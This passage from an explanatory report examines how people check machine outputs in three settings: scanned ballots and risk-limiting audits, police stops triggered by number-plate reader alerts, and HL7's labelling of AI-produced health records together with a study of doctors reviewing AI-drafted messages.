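But the original snapshot also keeps the darkness score of every oval. According to VotingWorks' *VxAdmin Function*, the computer that compiles the results can use these scores to flag marginal marks. If officials set a second, lower threshold of 3%, any score of at least 3% but below the main threshold of 7% sends the ballot to the adjudication queue. Officials can then raise the main threshold to exclude more stray marks, because people will still see many of the faint marks below it.

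By default, the queue contains only ballots with write-ins. Officials have to switch on review of marginal marks, overvotes, undervotes and blank ballots. Even then, the scanner's measurements determine which ballots people see. A voter who circles the ovals may leave so little ink inside them that every score falls below the marginal threshold. An adjudicator would see that ballot only if the office also reviews undervotes or blank ballots.

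The adjudicator sees the whole ballot, with the doubtful contests highlighted. *Adjudication*, in VotingWorks' user manual, explains that the adjudicator can dismiss a marginal mark or tick the candidate's box to count it. In version 4.1, captions show where the adjudicator's values differ from the scanner's, and changes don't affect the totals until the adjudicator confirms them. The display keeps the two readings distinct, but it shows the machine's answer first, which can lead to automation bias.

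The software can also use fixed rules to check the human decision. If an adjudicator assigns a write-in to a candidate whose oval is also marked, the software warns of a double vote.

Officials often need totals before adjudicators have finished. VotingWorks handles unconfirmed items in several ways:

| Item awaiting a decision | Treatment in the totals |
|---|---|
| Write-in with a filled oval | separate line, "Unadjudicated Write-In" |
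| Write-in name beside an empty oval | undervote |
| Faint mark | undervote |
| Any centrally scanned ballot in the queue | left out, if officials choose this setting in version 4.1 |

The separate line is the most informative. If it shows 300 votes and the leading candidate is ahead by 2,000, the unread names cannot change the result. Counting a faint mark as an undervote gives no sign that a vote is unresolved. VotingWorks' *Write-In Adjudication Report* notes that the tally can show fewer unadjudicated write-ins than the adjudication report, because the tally classes those with empty ovals as undervotes. Leaving out the whole ballot avoids counting an unconfirmed reading, but it delays clear votes, such as the one for Brandt.

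In *Cast vote records*, Kuriwaki, Reece and colleagues (2024) released records covering 42.7 million voters in the 2020 US election. Their "undervote" category includes both blank contests and marks that the machine could not interpret, so researchers studying abstention cannot separate the two from that category alone.

### Confirming an outcome by sampling

If the scanner misreads a ballot without flagging it, adjudicators don't see that ballot. Comparing totals may not reveal the error either. Kuriwaki and colleagues released data only for counties where each candidate's total was within 1% of the official result, but two opposite errors in individual records would cancel out in the totals.

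A stronger check compares individual paper ballots with their records. EAC's *Draft Audit Standards* (2026) defines a risk-limiting audit as one that checks a sample of ballots and has a preset chance of correcting a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at most a 10% chance of going uncorrected. This doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the announced winner lost.

For a ballot-comparison audit, officials draw ballots at random and match each one to its electronic record. VotingWorks' *Audit Procedure* describes a scanner that can print a unique identifier on each sheet for this purpose. In the audit shown in *Risk-Limiting Audit*, from Arapahoe County, Colorado, bipartisan teams enter the votes they see on the paper, and software compares their entries with the electronic records. This can avoid automation bias, because the teams don't need to see the machine's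 answer before giving their own.

The audit can test adjudicators as well as scanners. VotingWorks' *Cast Vote Records (CVRs)*, a guide to preparing files for its audit software, calls for each recorded vote together with any override. If the sample agrees closely enough with the records, the audit stops. Otherwise officials examine more ballots and may have to count all of them by hand.

Suppose the treasurer's race has 40,000 ballots. The records give Marlow 20,600 votes and her opponent, Tomas Quill, 18,600, and 800 ballots have no valid vote. Marlow leads by 2,000 votes, or 5% of all ballots. One wrong record can inflate this lead by at most two votes, which happens when it credits Marlow with a vote for Quill. So if Marlow didn't really win, at least 1,000 records, or 2.5%, must be wrong. The chance that n random ballots would all match their records is then at most 0.975ⁿ, which falls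 below 10% at n = 91.

The statistician Philip Stark's published formula requires a slightly larger sample, because it allows the audit to continue after a few discrepancies without going straight to a full count. For a 10% risk limit, and leaving aside errors that understate the winner's lead, the formula is approximately

n = (4.8 + 1.4a + 7b) / m.

Here m is the lead as a share of all ballots, a is the number of sampled records that overstate the lead by one vote, and b is the number that overstate it by two. With no discrepancies, officials need to sample 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots. If Castellan's ballot is in the sample and the auditors decide that the stroke wasn't a vote, a becomes 1 and the required sample grows to 124. A record that gives Marlow a vote cast for Quill would make b 1 and raise the required sample from 96 to 236.

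The formula uses the lead as a percentage, so a 5% lead among four million ballots would also require 96. A lead of 0.5% would require 960.

The sample can be this small because the audit tests only whether Marlow won. It can pass with some records wrong, as long as there are too few to change the winner. If all 96 ballots match their records, the 90% upper bound on wrong records in this race is still about 950 out of 40,000. Nobody has compared the other 39,904 ballots with their records, and the audit of the treasurer's race doesn't confirm the result for clerk.

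A database should therefore mark only the 96 sampled records as "compared with paper". The contest can have its own status, such as "outcome confirmed at a 10% risk limit". An accounts department would need the same distinction, because a sample might show that its annual total is accurate enough but couldn't confirm the amount due to Lindqvist Tools.

The audit also depends on a trustworthy paper record. Stark (2024) concluded that two machine counts and an audit of one election did not establish who had won. Officials had not kept secure custody of the ballots or accounted for them properly, and the reported audit results left out some votes that the auditors had counted. Most voters had also used ballot-marking devices, machines that print the voter's choices on paper. If such a device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the paper and the cast vote record will agree, so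 comparing them cannot reveal the error.

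## Number-plate readers: police stops made on unconfirmed readings

Police officers may have to judge a doubtful number plate while following the car, whereas election officials can set a doubtful ballot aside until someone has time to examine it. If the officers make a mistake, they can end up holding an innocent driver at gunpoint.

### From a camera to a stop

Number-plate readers are cameras on poles or police cars, with software that reads the plates of the vehicles they photograph. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examines their use by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The department's cameras made 210,568,103 readings in August and September 2025 alone. A reading can lead to a stop in five steps:

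1. The camera photographs the vehicle.
2. Software reads the plate number from the photograph.
3. A program looks for that number on "hot lists" of vehicles linked to thefts, other crimes or missing people.
4. If the program finds the number, an alert appears on the computer in a police car.
5. An officer decides whether to stop the vehicle.

Police policies usually call for a person to check an alert before a stop. An officer should compare the number in the alert with the photograph and the plate on the vehicle to confirm that the software read it correctly. Someone should also check that the list entry is right and still current, because even if the plate was read correctly, the police may already have recovered the car.

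The software can't do much of this checking itself. American number plates have no check digit, so a misread plate usually looks like any other plate number. Most misreadings have no immediate effect because they don't match a wanted vehicle on a hot list, and the police hear only about those that do.

In Los Angeles, a number-plate reader alert doesn't immediately show why a vehicle is on the list, so officers have to look that up. They often approach with extreme caution or make a "high-risk" stop, calling for backup and ordering the driver out of the car.

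### The plate nobody read

On the night of 30 March 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car fitted with a plate reader. The software misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a wanted vehicle. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, Judge William Sessions (2014) describes the stop that followed.

The photograph was too blurred to read, and Officer Alberto Esparza couldn't see the plate itself. He and a colleague already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert in case another officer could act on it. He also asked the dispatcher whether police were looking for plate 5SOW750. The dispatcher said they were, and that the number belonged to a grey GMC truck.

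Sergeant Ja Han Kim, patrolling nearby, saw a dark Lexus whose plate began with the same three characters. Kim knew that the wanted number belonged to a truck, but followed the Lexus and stopped behind it at a red light without reading the whole plate. When backup arrived, Kim pulled Green over. At least four officers were present, and they pointed their guns at her while she knelt and Kim handcuffed her. Kim checked the full number only after searching Green and her car. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports that when the officers discovered the mistake, one asked, "It's not a seven?" and another answered, "No, three five zero."

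San Francisco trained its officers to check both the plate and the list. The dispatcher checked the list correctly but used the number from the software, so this check couldn't reveal the misreading. Kim assumed that Esparza had checked the plate because Esparza hadn't said otherwise. No written policy made either of them responsible for checking it.

The trial judge considered Kim's assumption reasonable and dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2014, holding that a jury could find it unreasonable to treat Esparza's silence as confirmation, particularly when the car was the wrong make and colour. The court did not rule that Kim had broken the law. It said that if Esparza had compared the plates and mistakenly reported a match, Kim could reasonably have relied on that report.

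The Ninth Circuit went further in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024). According to the court's summary, *Green* and an earlier case had clearly established that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop based only on reasonable suspicion. Even a properly checked alert may therefore not justify drawing guns.

A similar stop happened in Sherwood, Arkansas, on 11 February 2026. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that a camera made by Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, misread the plate of a family's SUV. Officers detained the parents at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. According to BroBible's *Arkansas Cops Order Family Out Of SUV At Gunpoint*, an officer radioed the number to the dispatcher and found that the software had read an X as a Y. The car-news site Carscoops reports that both adults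 were already in handcuffs when the officers cleared up the mistake.

The institute, which is suing two cities over their cameras, found at least 27 wrongful stops, detentions or arrests since 2018 in news reports and court records. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers had pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. About a third of the cases began with a machine error. In the others, people had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed. The true number is probably higher, and frightening stops are more likely than uneventful ones to reach a newspaper or a court.

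### Why a few misreadings can produce mostly false alerts

As an invented example, suppose a million vehicles pass a city's cameras and the police want 100 of them. The software misreads 5% of plates, and one in 200 of the misread numbers happens to be on a hot list.

| Vehicles | Number passing | Misread plates | Alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wanted | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Not wanted | 999,900 | 49,995 | 250 |

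The police get 345 alerts, of which 250 (72%) are false, even though the software causes a false alert for only one vehicle in 4,000. It also misses five wanted vehicles, which nobody would find by reviewing the alerts. If the misread rate fell to 1%, there would be about 50 false alerts and 99 true ones, so a third would still be false.

In general, let w be the share of passing vehicles that the police want, m the misread rate, and h the chance that a misread number is on a list. The share of alerts that are false is then approximately

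mh / (mh + w(1 − m)).

This result depends on how much h exceeds w, as well as on how rare wanted vehicles are. In the example, h is 50 times as large as w. If the two were equal, only 5% of alerts would be false, the same as the misread rate. But h can be much larger because a list may contain many vehicles that never pass the cameras. A stolen car may be in pieces or in another state, but its number stays on the list, where a misread plate can match it. Such entries add false alerts but no true ones.

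Police in Roseville, California, found that of 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies, 1,011 (71%) were misreadings and 416 were correct matches. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) explains that this is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. Calculating the second share would require the total number of readings and a check of those that caused no alert.

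According to Davis Vanguard, Business Insider reporters reviewed police records and found that Flock's software had flagged one man's car at least six times because it read a 9 on his plate as an 8. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be responsible, but the alerts continued. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that officers now know to ignore alerts for his plate, and raises the question of what would happen if someone really stole the car.

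Flock replied that Roseville's installation was unusual. The city wanted to photograph only the backs of vehicles, to keep drivers' faces out of the pictures. It also had older cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. Jalopnik objects that Flock installs and maintains the equipment, so the company could have dealt with these problems. Flock's explanation may well be right, and if the position of a camera matters this much, a city can't rely on an accuracy figure measured somewhere else.

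The company's figures are difficult to compare because one is per character and the other is per plate. Davis Vanguard reports a claim that the cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions. If errors were independent, 96% accuracy per character would mean that about 75% of seven-character plates (0.96⁷) were read entirely correctly. The Institute for Justice cites another Flock claim, that the cameras accurately capture 93% of plates. With independent errors, that would require about 99% accuracy per character.

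Both claims could be true, because errors tend to cluster. A muddy plate may account for several wrong characters while many other plates have none. But Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a public-relations firm, notes that Flock has not published its method. So neither claim is a good substitute for a city's own count of whole plates.

### Correct readings of outdated lists

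The Los Angeles review examined two months of alerts from the Axon in-car cameras and found a different kind of false alert. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the alert, but further investigation showed that the vehicle wasn't stolen. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles after other alerts, and 68 stops led to 74 arrests.

The software had read those plates correctly, as far as the officers could tell. The review's explanation is that a plate can stay on a hot list after the police recover the vehicle. The state's database keeps an entry until the agency that made it removes it. Entries by the county sheriff's department don't expire automatically either, but the LAPD's own manual entries expire after three days.

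The police department gave a similar explanation in a reply quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, saying the cases "generally result from the timing of record updates" outside its control. Another police force, or the owner, may be slow to clear a plate after the vehicle turns up. Neither the review nor this reply gives the number of outdated entries among the 161, so some may have had another cause.

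News reports have sometimes claimed more than the review supports. 404 Media says that the police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the review counts alerts and does not give the number that led to a stop. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes the alerts to Flock's cameras, but they came from Axon's. The LAPD did let its agreement with Flock expire that month, citing concerns about civil liberties and control of the data, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*.

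Red Banyan reports that 161 of 498 alerts, about one in three, were false. The 498 counts only those 161 cases and the 337 recoveries, and leaves out thousands of other alerts. The one-in-three figure is also not a misread rate, because officers had accepted all 161 readings as correct.

This figure is easy to confuse with two others from the Institute for Justice. The first is that a third of the institute's wrongful-stop cases began with a machine error. The second is that in Oak Park, Illinois, a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts typically ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems.

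The review could not establish what usually happened after an alert. The in-car system reported about 50,180 alerts for 5,911 different plates. For 4,575 alerts the recorded outcome was "no action taken", but the program also stores that answer if the officer selects nothing, so decisions not to act can't be distinguished from forms left blank.

Officers could choose only one outcome, even if a stop involved both an arrest and a recovered car. When several police cars came to the same scene, each could record a different result. The review found 1,182 alerts for which the plate was right but the recorded action was wrong. The published categories add up to more than 5,911, so they must overlap or mix alerts with plates.

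The application also recorded no outcomes for alerts from roof-mounted cameras. The 210.6 million readings include those from cameras on roofs and poles, so dividing 161 by that total would not give an error rate. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General recommended a standard way to document stops that begin with an alert.

Outdated entries can also lead to repeated stops. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* describes a Wisconsin driver whom police stopped with guns drawn twice in one week. Milwaukee police said someone should have deleted the alert days earlier.

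Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* reports that police in Colorado repeatedly stopped a man named Kyle Dausman because of an open warrant for someone else with a similar plate. The police had entered the number with both the letter O and a zero. A correction is of limited use if it doesn't reach every copy of the list, and one police chief could suppress the alerts only in his own village. The county sheriff's office and the state police each told the news outlet 9NEWS that the other was responsible for the warrant.

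A person and a program can also make the same mistake. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a writer whom police detained while he was driving a car with the plate 34 10 DTM. The police were looking for 34 03 DTM, but someone had entered it as 34 DTM, leaving out the small digits in the middle. Flock's software left out the small digits on the writer's plate too, so the reading matched the list entry exactly. According to Schneier, the response was that officers are trained to notice the difference between 34 DTM and 34 10 DTM. They can do so only if they look at the car's plate, because the reading and the list entry are both 34 DTM.

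### Rules that require a check

Written rules differ in what an officer must confirm before a stop. Sessions quotes a 2010 model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which requires officers to compare the plates but to check the list only "when circumstances allow". Under the Los Angeles policy, staff "shall attempt to verify" records.

Jalopnik's article on Roseville names Virginia among six states whose laws require verification before a stop. Virginia's law lets officers either confirm that the vehicle matches the database or find independent grounds for stopping it.

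| Rule | Compare the plate with the alert | Check that the listing is current |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco practice, 2009 | required, but no officer assigned | required, but no officer assigned |
| Police chiefs' model policy, 2010 | required | when circumstances allow |
| Los Angeles | attempt required | attempt required |
| Roseville | required of dispatcher and officer | required of dispatcher |
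| Virginia | required unless there are independent grounds | not part of confirming the match |

An officer could satisfy Virginia's matching requirement and still stop the owner of a recovered car, because the plate would match the outdated entry. Roseville's procedure covers that case by having the dispatcher compare the photograph with the list and ask the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the vehicle. An officer then has to see the plate itself and read the number back to the dispatcher.

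Esparza's radio message gave a plate number and a description of a car, and it would have sounded the same if Esparza had read the plate. Kim had to guess whether anyone had, and the wording of a rule would not have solved that problem. The more people handle an alert, the easier it is to assume that one of them has checked it.

An alert that stored each check separately could have shown Kim this:

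| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Plate number | 5SOW750, read by software |
| Compared with the plate on the car | no |
| Number on the wanted list | yes, confirmed by dispatcher |
| Vehicle registered under this number | grey GMC truck |
| Vehicle seen | burgundy Lexus |

The second line should show "no" until someone enters a result. If it were blank, or the program filled in an answer as it does in Los Angeles, the next officer would again have to guess. The display should also name the person who made each check, so that the next officer knows whom to ask.

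This display would show Kim that the check was missing, but it wouldn't make Kim do it. Roseville's read-back does more to make the check happen, because the officer has to give every character. But the officer already knows which number to expect, and could read it from the alert or misread a 9 on the plate as the expected 8. The dispatcher could reduce that risk by asking for the number on the car without repeating the one in the alert, and letting a program compare the two, much as Colorado's election auditors do with votes. None of the police sources tests whether this would prevent wrongful stops.

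Roseville reports that none of its 1,011 misreadings led to a stop or an arrest. This is encouraging, but officers may not have caught every error at the roadside, because dispatchers had already compared the photographs and some cars had probably gone before an officer could find them. Officers who know that most alerts are wrong may also check more carefully than officers who rarely see an error.

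A police force may also lack the time to check every alert thoroughly. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Flock's cameras in Oakland, California, produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because there were so many, which spares them the false alerts but also hides any true ones.

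## Health records: a permanent label for AI-produced data

A laboratory result may stay in a patient's record for decades. Hospitals send it on to specialists, insurers and researchers, and a doctor who reads it years later usually can't ask anyone how it got there. Any information that doctor needs about the value's origin therefore has to be stored and sent with it.

### A label on every record that AI touched

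Many health systems exchange data in a format called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). FHIR divides a patient's record into units called resources. One resource might hold the patient's name and date of birth, another a single laboratory result, and a third the report that interprets several results. The standards organisation HL7 maintains the format and has written a guide to marking data that AI produced or changed.

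HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* uses three devices, of which only the first is compulsory:

- **Resource label:** software must add the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to any resource that AI influenced, even if AI changed only one field.
- **Element label:** software may also put the code on the particular fields that AI produced or changed.
- **Provenance record:** a separate resource may name the AI system, its inputs, the time and any person who verified the output.

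The AIAST code goes in the same metadata field of every resource, so a program can look for it without first determining whether the resource is a blood test or a prescription.

HL7's guide defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that handles health data in a way that might affect later confidence in the data. Software that reads a number from a scan would count. But the guide relies on the system that produces the data to declare its use of AI, and doesn't cover detecting undeclared use. A missing label is therefore informative only if the sender follows the guide. Results that software extracted before the guide existed probably have no label either.

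The guide isn't final. HL7 put a draft to a ballot in January 2026. The text from November is labeled version 1.0.0 and "STU 1", a first standard for trial use, but HL7 describes it as a continuous build that changes regularly and is "not an authorized publication". Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a meeting with some of the guide's authors, reports that formal publication was still a target in August and that a second ballot was possible. A hospital that adopts the guide now should record which build it followed.

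HL7 made the resource label compulsory, which is the most important change since the ballot. A draft from mid-2026 only recommended labels because in some uses they "may have adverse effects", but it gave no examples. At the August meeting John Moehrke, one of the authors, argued for requiring the label because software that can't rely on it has to search for a provenance record every time.

HL7 also fixed a gap in the element labels. In the January draft, a report with one AI-written field had a code at the top indicating that there were labels inside. A program that checked only the top of the report for AIAST would have missed the AI-written field, so the current text requires AIAST at the top as well. HL7 also added a field for the certainty of an AI inference, which lets the record include confidence scores but doesn't make them more reliable.

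### One blood test, from PDF to record

HL7's worked example starts with a PDF of laboratory results for a fictitious patient, Alton Walsh. An AI system reads the PDF and creates two resources, one for the patient and one for the result. The example contains these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Patient | Alton Walsh, born 13 April 1969 |
| Test | Hemoglobin A1c, mass per volume, in blood |
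| Date | 18 February 2025 |
| Result | 9.4% |
| Reference range | 4.0–6.0% |
| Status | final |

Hemoglobin A1c reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A result of 9.4% is far above the reference range and would usually lead a doctor to start or change treatment for diabetes.

AI created both resources, so both need the AIAST label. Labels on single fields would add little here, because every field came from the software. Field labels would be more useful if the laboratory had sent the number electronically and AI had only added the interpretation "high". The resource would still need AIAST at the top, but a second label on the interpretation would show that the 9.4% came from the laboratory.

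HL7 illustrates this with a diagnostic report in which AI wrote only the conclusion, a blood infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. A program that can't accept AI-influenced data can drop that conclusion and still use the rest of the report.

The provenance record for Walsh's result lists the AI system as author, a person as verifier and the PDF as the input. Other provenance records can also include the prompt (the instruction given to the model) and a model card (a document describing how developers built and trained the model). The provenance record links to the laboratory result, but the result contains no link to the record. In *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post about the project, Moehrke explains that the label can flag that provenance may be worth searching for.

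The example also contains two apparent errors. The test's name specifies a concentration (mass per volume), but the result, 9.4%, is a proportion. HL7's *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results* also dates the extraction to 1 October 2023, more than 16 months before the blood test. These errors don't matter in an illustration, but in a real record, a reviewer who compared only the number 9.4 with the PDF would miss both. Fixed rules could catch them by checking that the unit suits the test and that the extraction doesn't predate it.

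In FHIR, the status "final" means that the result is complete, not that anyone has compared the extracted value with the PDF. If the software had read 9.4 as 5.4, the result would still be "final" and correctly labelled AIAST. The 5.4 would also fall within the reference range, so Walsh's doctor would have no medical reason to question it.

### The same label before and after review

If a doctor, Nadia Ferreira, now opens the PDF, finds 9.4% and approves the result, the AIAST label doesn't change. HL7 states that the code doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the AI's output or how much of the resource AI produced.

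HL7 considered a different approach in its January draft, which included experimental codes, one of them for content that an AI system originally reported and a clinician then reviewed and asserted. HL7 has since removed these codes. *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026), from the German software company cognovis, still has separate codes for review.

| Scheme | Before Ferreira's review | After it |
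|---|---|---|
| HL7, January 2026 draft | AI reported | clinician asserted from AI reported |
| HL7, November 2026 text | AI asserted | AI asserted |
| cognovis | AI-generated | human-reviewed or human-approved |

The last two German codes record that a review took place and still show that AI was involved, because both definitions refer to "AI content". But if one of them replaced the first code, a reader could no longer tell whether AI had generated the content or only helped with it. The codes also don't show whether Ferreira compared the result with the PDF or just thought it looked plausible.

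A carefully worded label may not help if other people use the same words differently. In Moehrke's 2025 post, "AI-assisted" means that a person was the main author and AI helped in some way. In the German software, a small "AI assisted" tag is to appear beside any field that AI touched, including values that a language model extracted. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a proposal for labelling web pages from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, uses "ai-assisted" to assert that human review occurred. A doctor who had learned the W3C meaning would take every tag in the German software to mean that a person had confirmed the value.

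Corrections are also hard to label. If the software had stored 5.4% and Ferreira changed it to 9.4%, the new number would come from a person, but the patient's name, the date and the test name would still come from the software. The resource would therefore keep its AIAST label, and only labels on individual elements could show that the number was now Ferreira's. The rejected 5.4% would also no longer be visible unless the hospital kept the earlier version, as the ballot format keeps the scanner's original reading.

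### Why the label should stay

Some users of the data need to know whether software first produced a value, whatever a doctor decided later. HL7 gives the example of training another AI model. Models trained mainly on the output of other models can get worse, so a developer may want to exclude every AI-influenced record. A researcher might want to analyse such records separately, in case the software makes a systematic error that doctors also overlook. If approval removed the label, these users could not quickly find the AI-influenced records.

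The label is also easy to check. A hospital receiving 10,000 results can sort them by looking at one field in each. To use provenance instead, it would have to search for the related records or ask the sender to include them. Even then, HL7 warns, finding no provenance wouldn't rule out AI involvement, because provenance is optional.

Keeping the label matters most when someone discovers a fault in the software. Suppose a hospital has 600,000 results with the AIAST label, and one version of a model, which produced 8,000 of them, turns out to confuse 5 with 9. The hospital must recheck those 8,000, including the ones doctors approved, because a doctor may have approved a misreading. If approval had removed the labels, the hospital might not know that AI had been involved.

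But the label alone can't separate the 8,000 from the other 592,000, since AIAST doesn't name the model. HL7 acknowledges that this search depends on the optional provenance record, and advises organisations that need to search this way to make the record compulsory in their own rules. For laboratory results, requiring it seems well worth the storage, because a hospital can't add the model's name after it finds the fault unless it kept that information somewhere else.

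Even a provenance record may not be enough if several programs worked on the value. If one program turns the PDF into text and another puts the text into fields, a record that names only the second can't be used to trace errors by the first. Gino Canessa, a Microsoft engineer at the August meeting, pointed out that a medical questionnaire filled in from a telephone call would need separate provenance for transcription, extraction and form-filling. Moehrke replied that the guide doesn't yet cover such chains. Malte Sussdorff of cognovis handles them by saving the transcript as its own resource, with its own label and provenance, before passing it to the next program.

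### When nearly everything has a label

A permanent label becomes less useful for directing attention as AI produces more of the record. This might happen with the German software, in which one program transcribes the doctor's speech, another removes identifying details, and a language model suggests entries for the record. The doctor approves the entries before the software saves them. In August, two practices with about ten doctors were using this system, and Sussdorff was adding the tags. If doctors dictate most of their notes, most fields will have a tag, even though a doctor will already have approved every tagged entry.

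Some invented figures show the effect. If 4% of AI-produced values are wrong, compared with 1% of other values, the usefulness of the label depends on how many values have it:

| Share of values with the label | Share of all values that are wrong | Risk of error in a labelled value, compared with the average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.3% | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 3.7% | 1.1 times |

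When only a tenth of the values are labelled, a doctor with little time does well to check those first. When 90% are labelled, checking them means checking almost everything, and their risk of error is barely above the average for all values. The labels are still accurate, but they barely help the doctor decide where to look.

HL7's broad definition of AI makes this problem worse, as does the rule that one changed field is enough to label a whole resource. If software corrects one term in a long report, the report gets the same code as one that AI wrote entirely. Element labels reduce the problem, but they are optional, and in Walsh's case every field would have one.

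Labels could also lead doctors to distrust good data. A doctor who saw AIAST beside Walsh's 9.4% might order another test instead of starting treatment, even though Ferreira had already checked the number. This may be the kind of adverse effect that the mid-2026 draft refers to. HL7 has published no experiment on whether doctors notice the label or act differently because of it, so both this worry and the hope that labels prompt checking are based only on reasoning.

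If doctors had reviewed 850 of a patient's 900 AI-produced values, a screen that marked only unconfirmed values would show 50 marks instead of 900. To do this, the software needs a record of which values someone has reviewed, and the compulsory part of HL7's guide doesn't include one.

Among organisations that follow the guide, the compulsory label shows which data AI produced, but recording whether anyone has confirmed the data is optional. This is the weakest point in the design. A hospital can follow the guide fully, have a doctor compare every AI-produced result with its source, and still send out records that look the same as those from a hospital that skipped the checks. The receiving doctor would have to repeat the checks or guess whether they had been done.

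### Laws that drop the label after review

Lawmakers in California and the European Union have taken the opposite approach in some cases, and let human review replace the label.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to messages about a patient's clinical information that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices create with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

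Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. Disclosure isn't required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the W3C group's proposal, European Commission guidance says that review means people with relevant knowledge examining the substance, and that correcting the spelling isn't enough. This is a higher standard than AB 3030 sets, though a publisher might find it hard to prove afterwards that an editor met it.

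| Rule | Material | Effect of human review |
|---|---|---|
| HL7's guide | health records that AI influenced | AIAST label stays |
| AB 3030 | AI-generated clinical messages to patients | notice no longer required |
| Article 50(4) | AI-generated text on matters of public interest | disclosure no longer required if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

There is a sensible argument for the two laws. A patient who gets a message about a blood test probably cares less about who drafted it than about whether a doctor vouches for it. The exception also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message. And the laws don't prevent a clinic from keeping the AIAST label on its stored copy when it sends the patient a message without a notice, so software can still keep a record of the message's origin.

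Both exceptions are based on the assumption that review makes the warning unnecessary. That is reasonable if reviewers catch most errors. If they don't, errors will reach patients without a warning.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers this danger. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of their own possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much.

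Article 50's disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later date applies to much medical AI. Software that only copies a number from a PDF may not count as a medical device, in which case Article 14 might never cover it.

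### What doctors missed in a simulated inbox

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review AI-written messages. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-generated draft reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, so the researchers could see whether the doctors removed them.

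The errors were either factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors didn't adequately correct them. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

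These ranges seem to describe the four drafts separately. If so, 7 to 9 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and another 4 to 8 edited it but left the error in. A clinic that treated any edit as proof of careful review would have counted the second group as careful.

The 20 doctors handled the four faulty drafts 80 times, and between 52 and 60 of the resulting messages still contained the error. If these had been real messages in California, AB 3030 would not have required a notice on any that the doctors had read.

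The study is small, and all the doctors worked for one hospital system. They may have taken less care than usual because no real patient would receive the replies. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and doctors may get out of the habit of looking for errors if they are rarer in a real inbox. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many of the same omissions they would have made writing alone. The study is therefore better evidence that doctors miss errors during review than that automation bias is the cause.

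Checking Walsh's blood test is also easier than checking a message for something that isn't there, because Ferreira has a number and a PDF to compare it with. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, which was closer to this task, participants caught 82% of errors in the digits.

The difference affects how far readers can trust a value labeled "reviewed by a clinician." If 4% of values are wrong and reviewers correct 30% of the errors, 2.8% of values are still wrong, compared with about 0.7% if reviewers correct 82%. A record that names a human verifier looks the same in both cases. HL7 suggests that readers might rely on verified results "with less scrutiny," but this is safe only if readers know what the verifier did.

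A hospital could store that information alongside the provenance record. The entry for Walsh's result might contain:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what first produced the value? | software, from a PDF |
| Does the number match the PDF? | yes, checked by Nadia Ferreira |
| Does the unit suit the test name? | no, automatic check failed |
| Does the PDF belong to this patient? | not checked |

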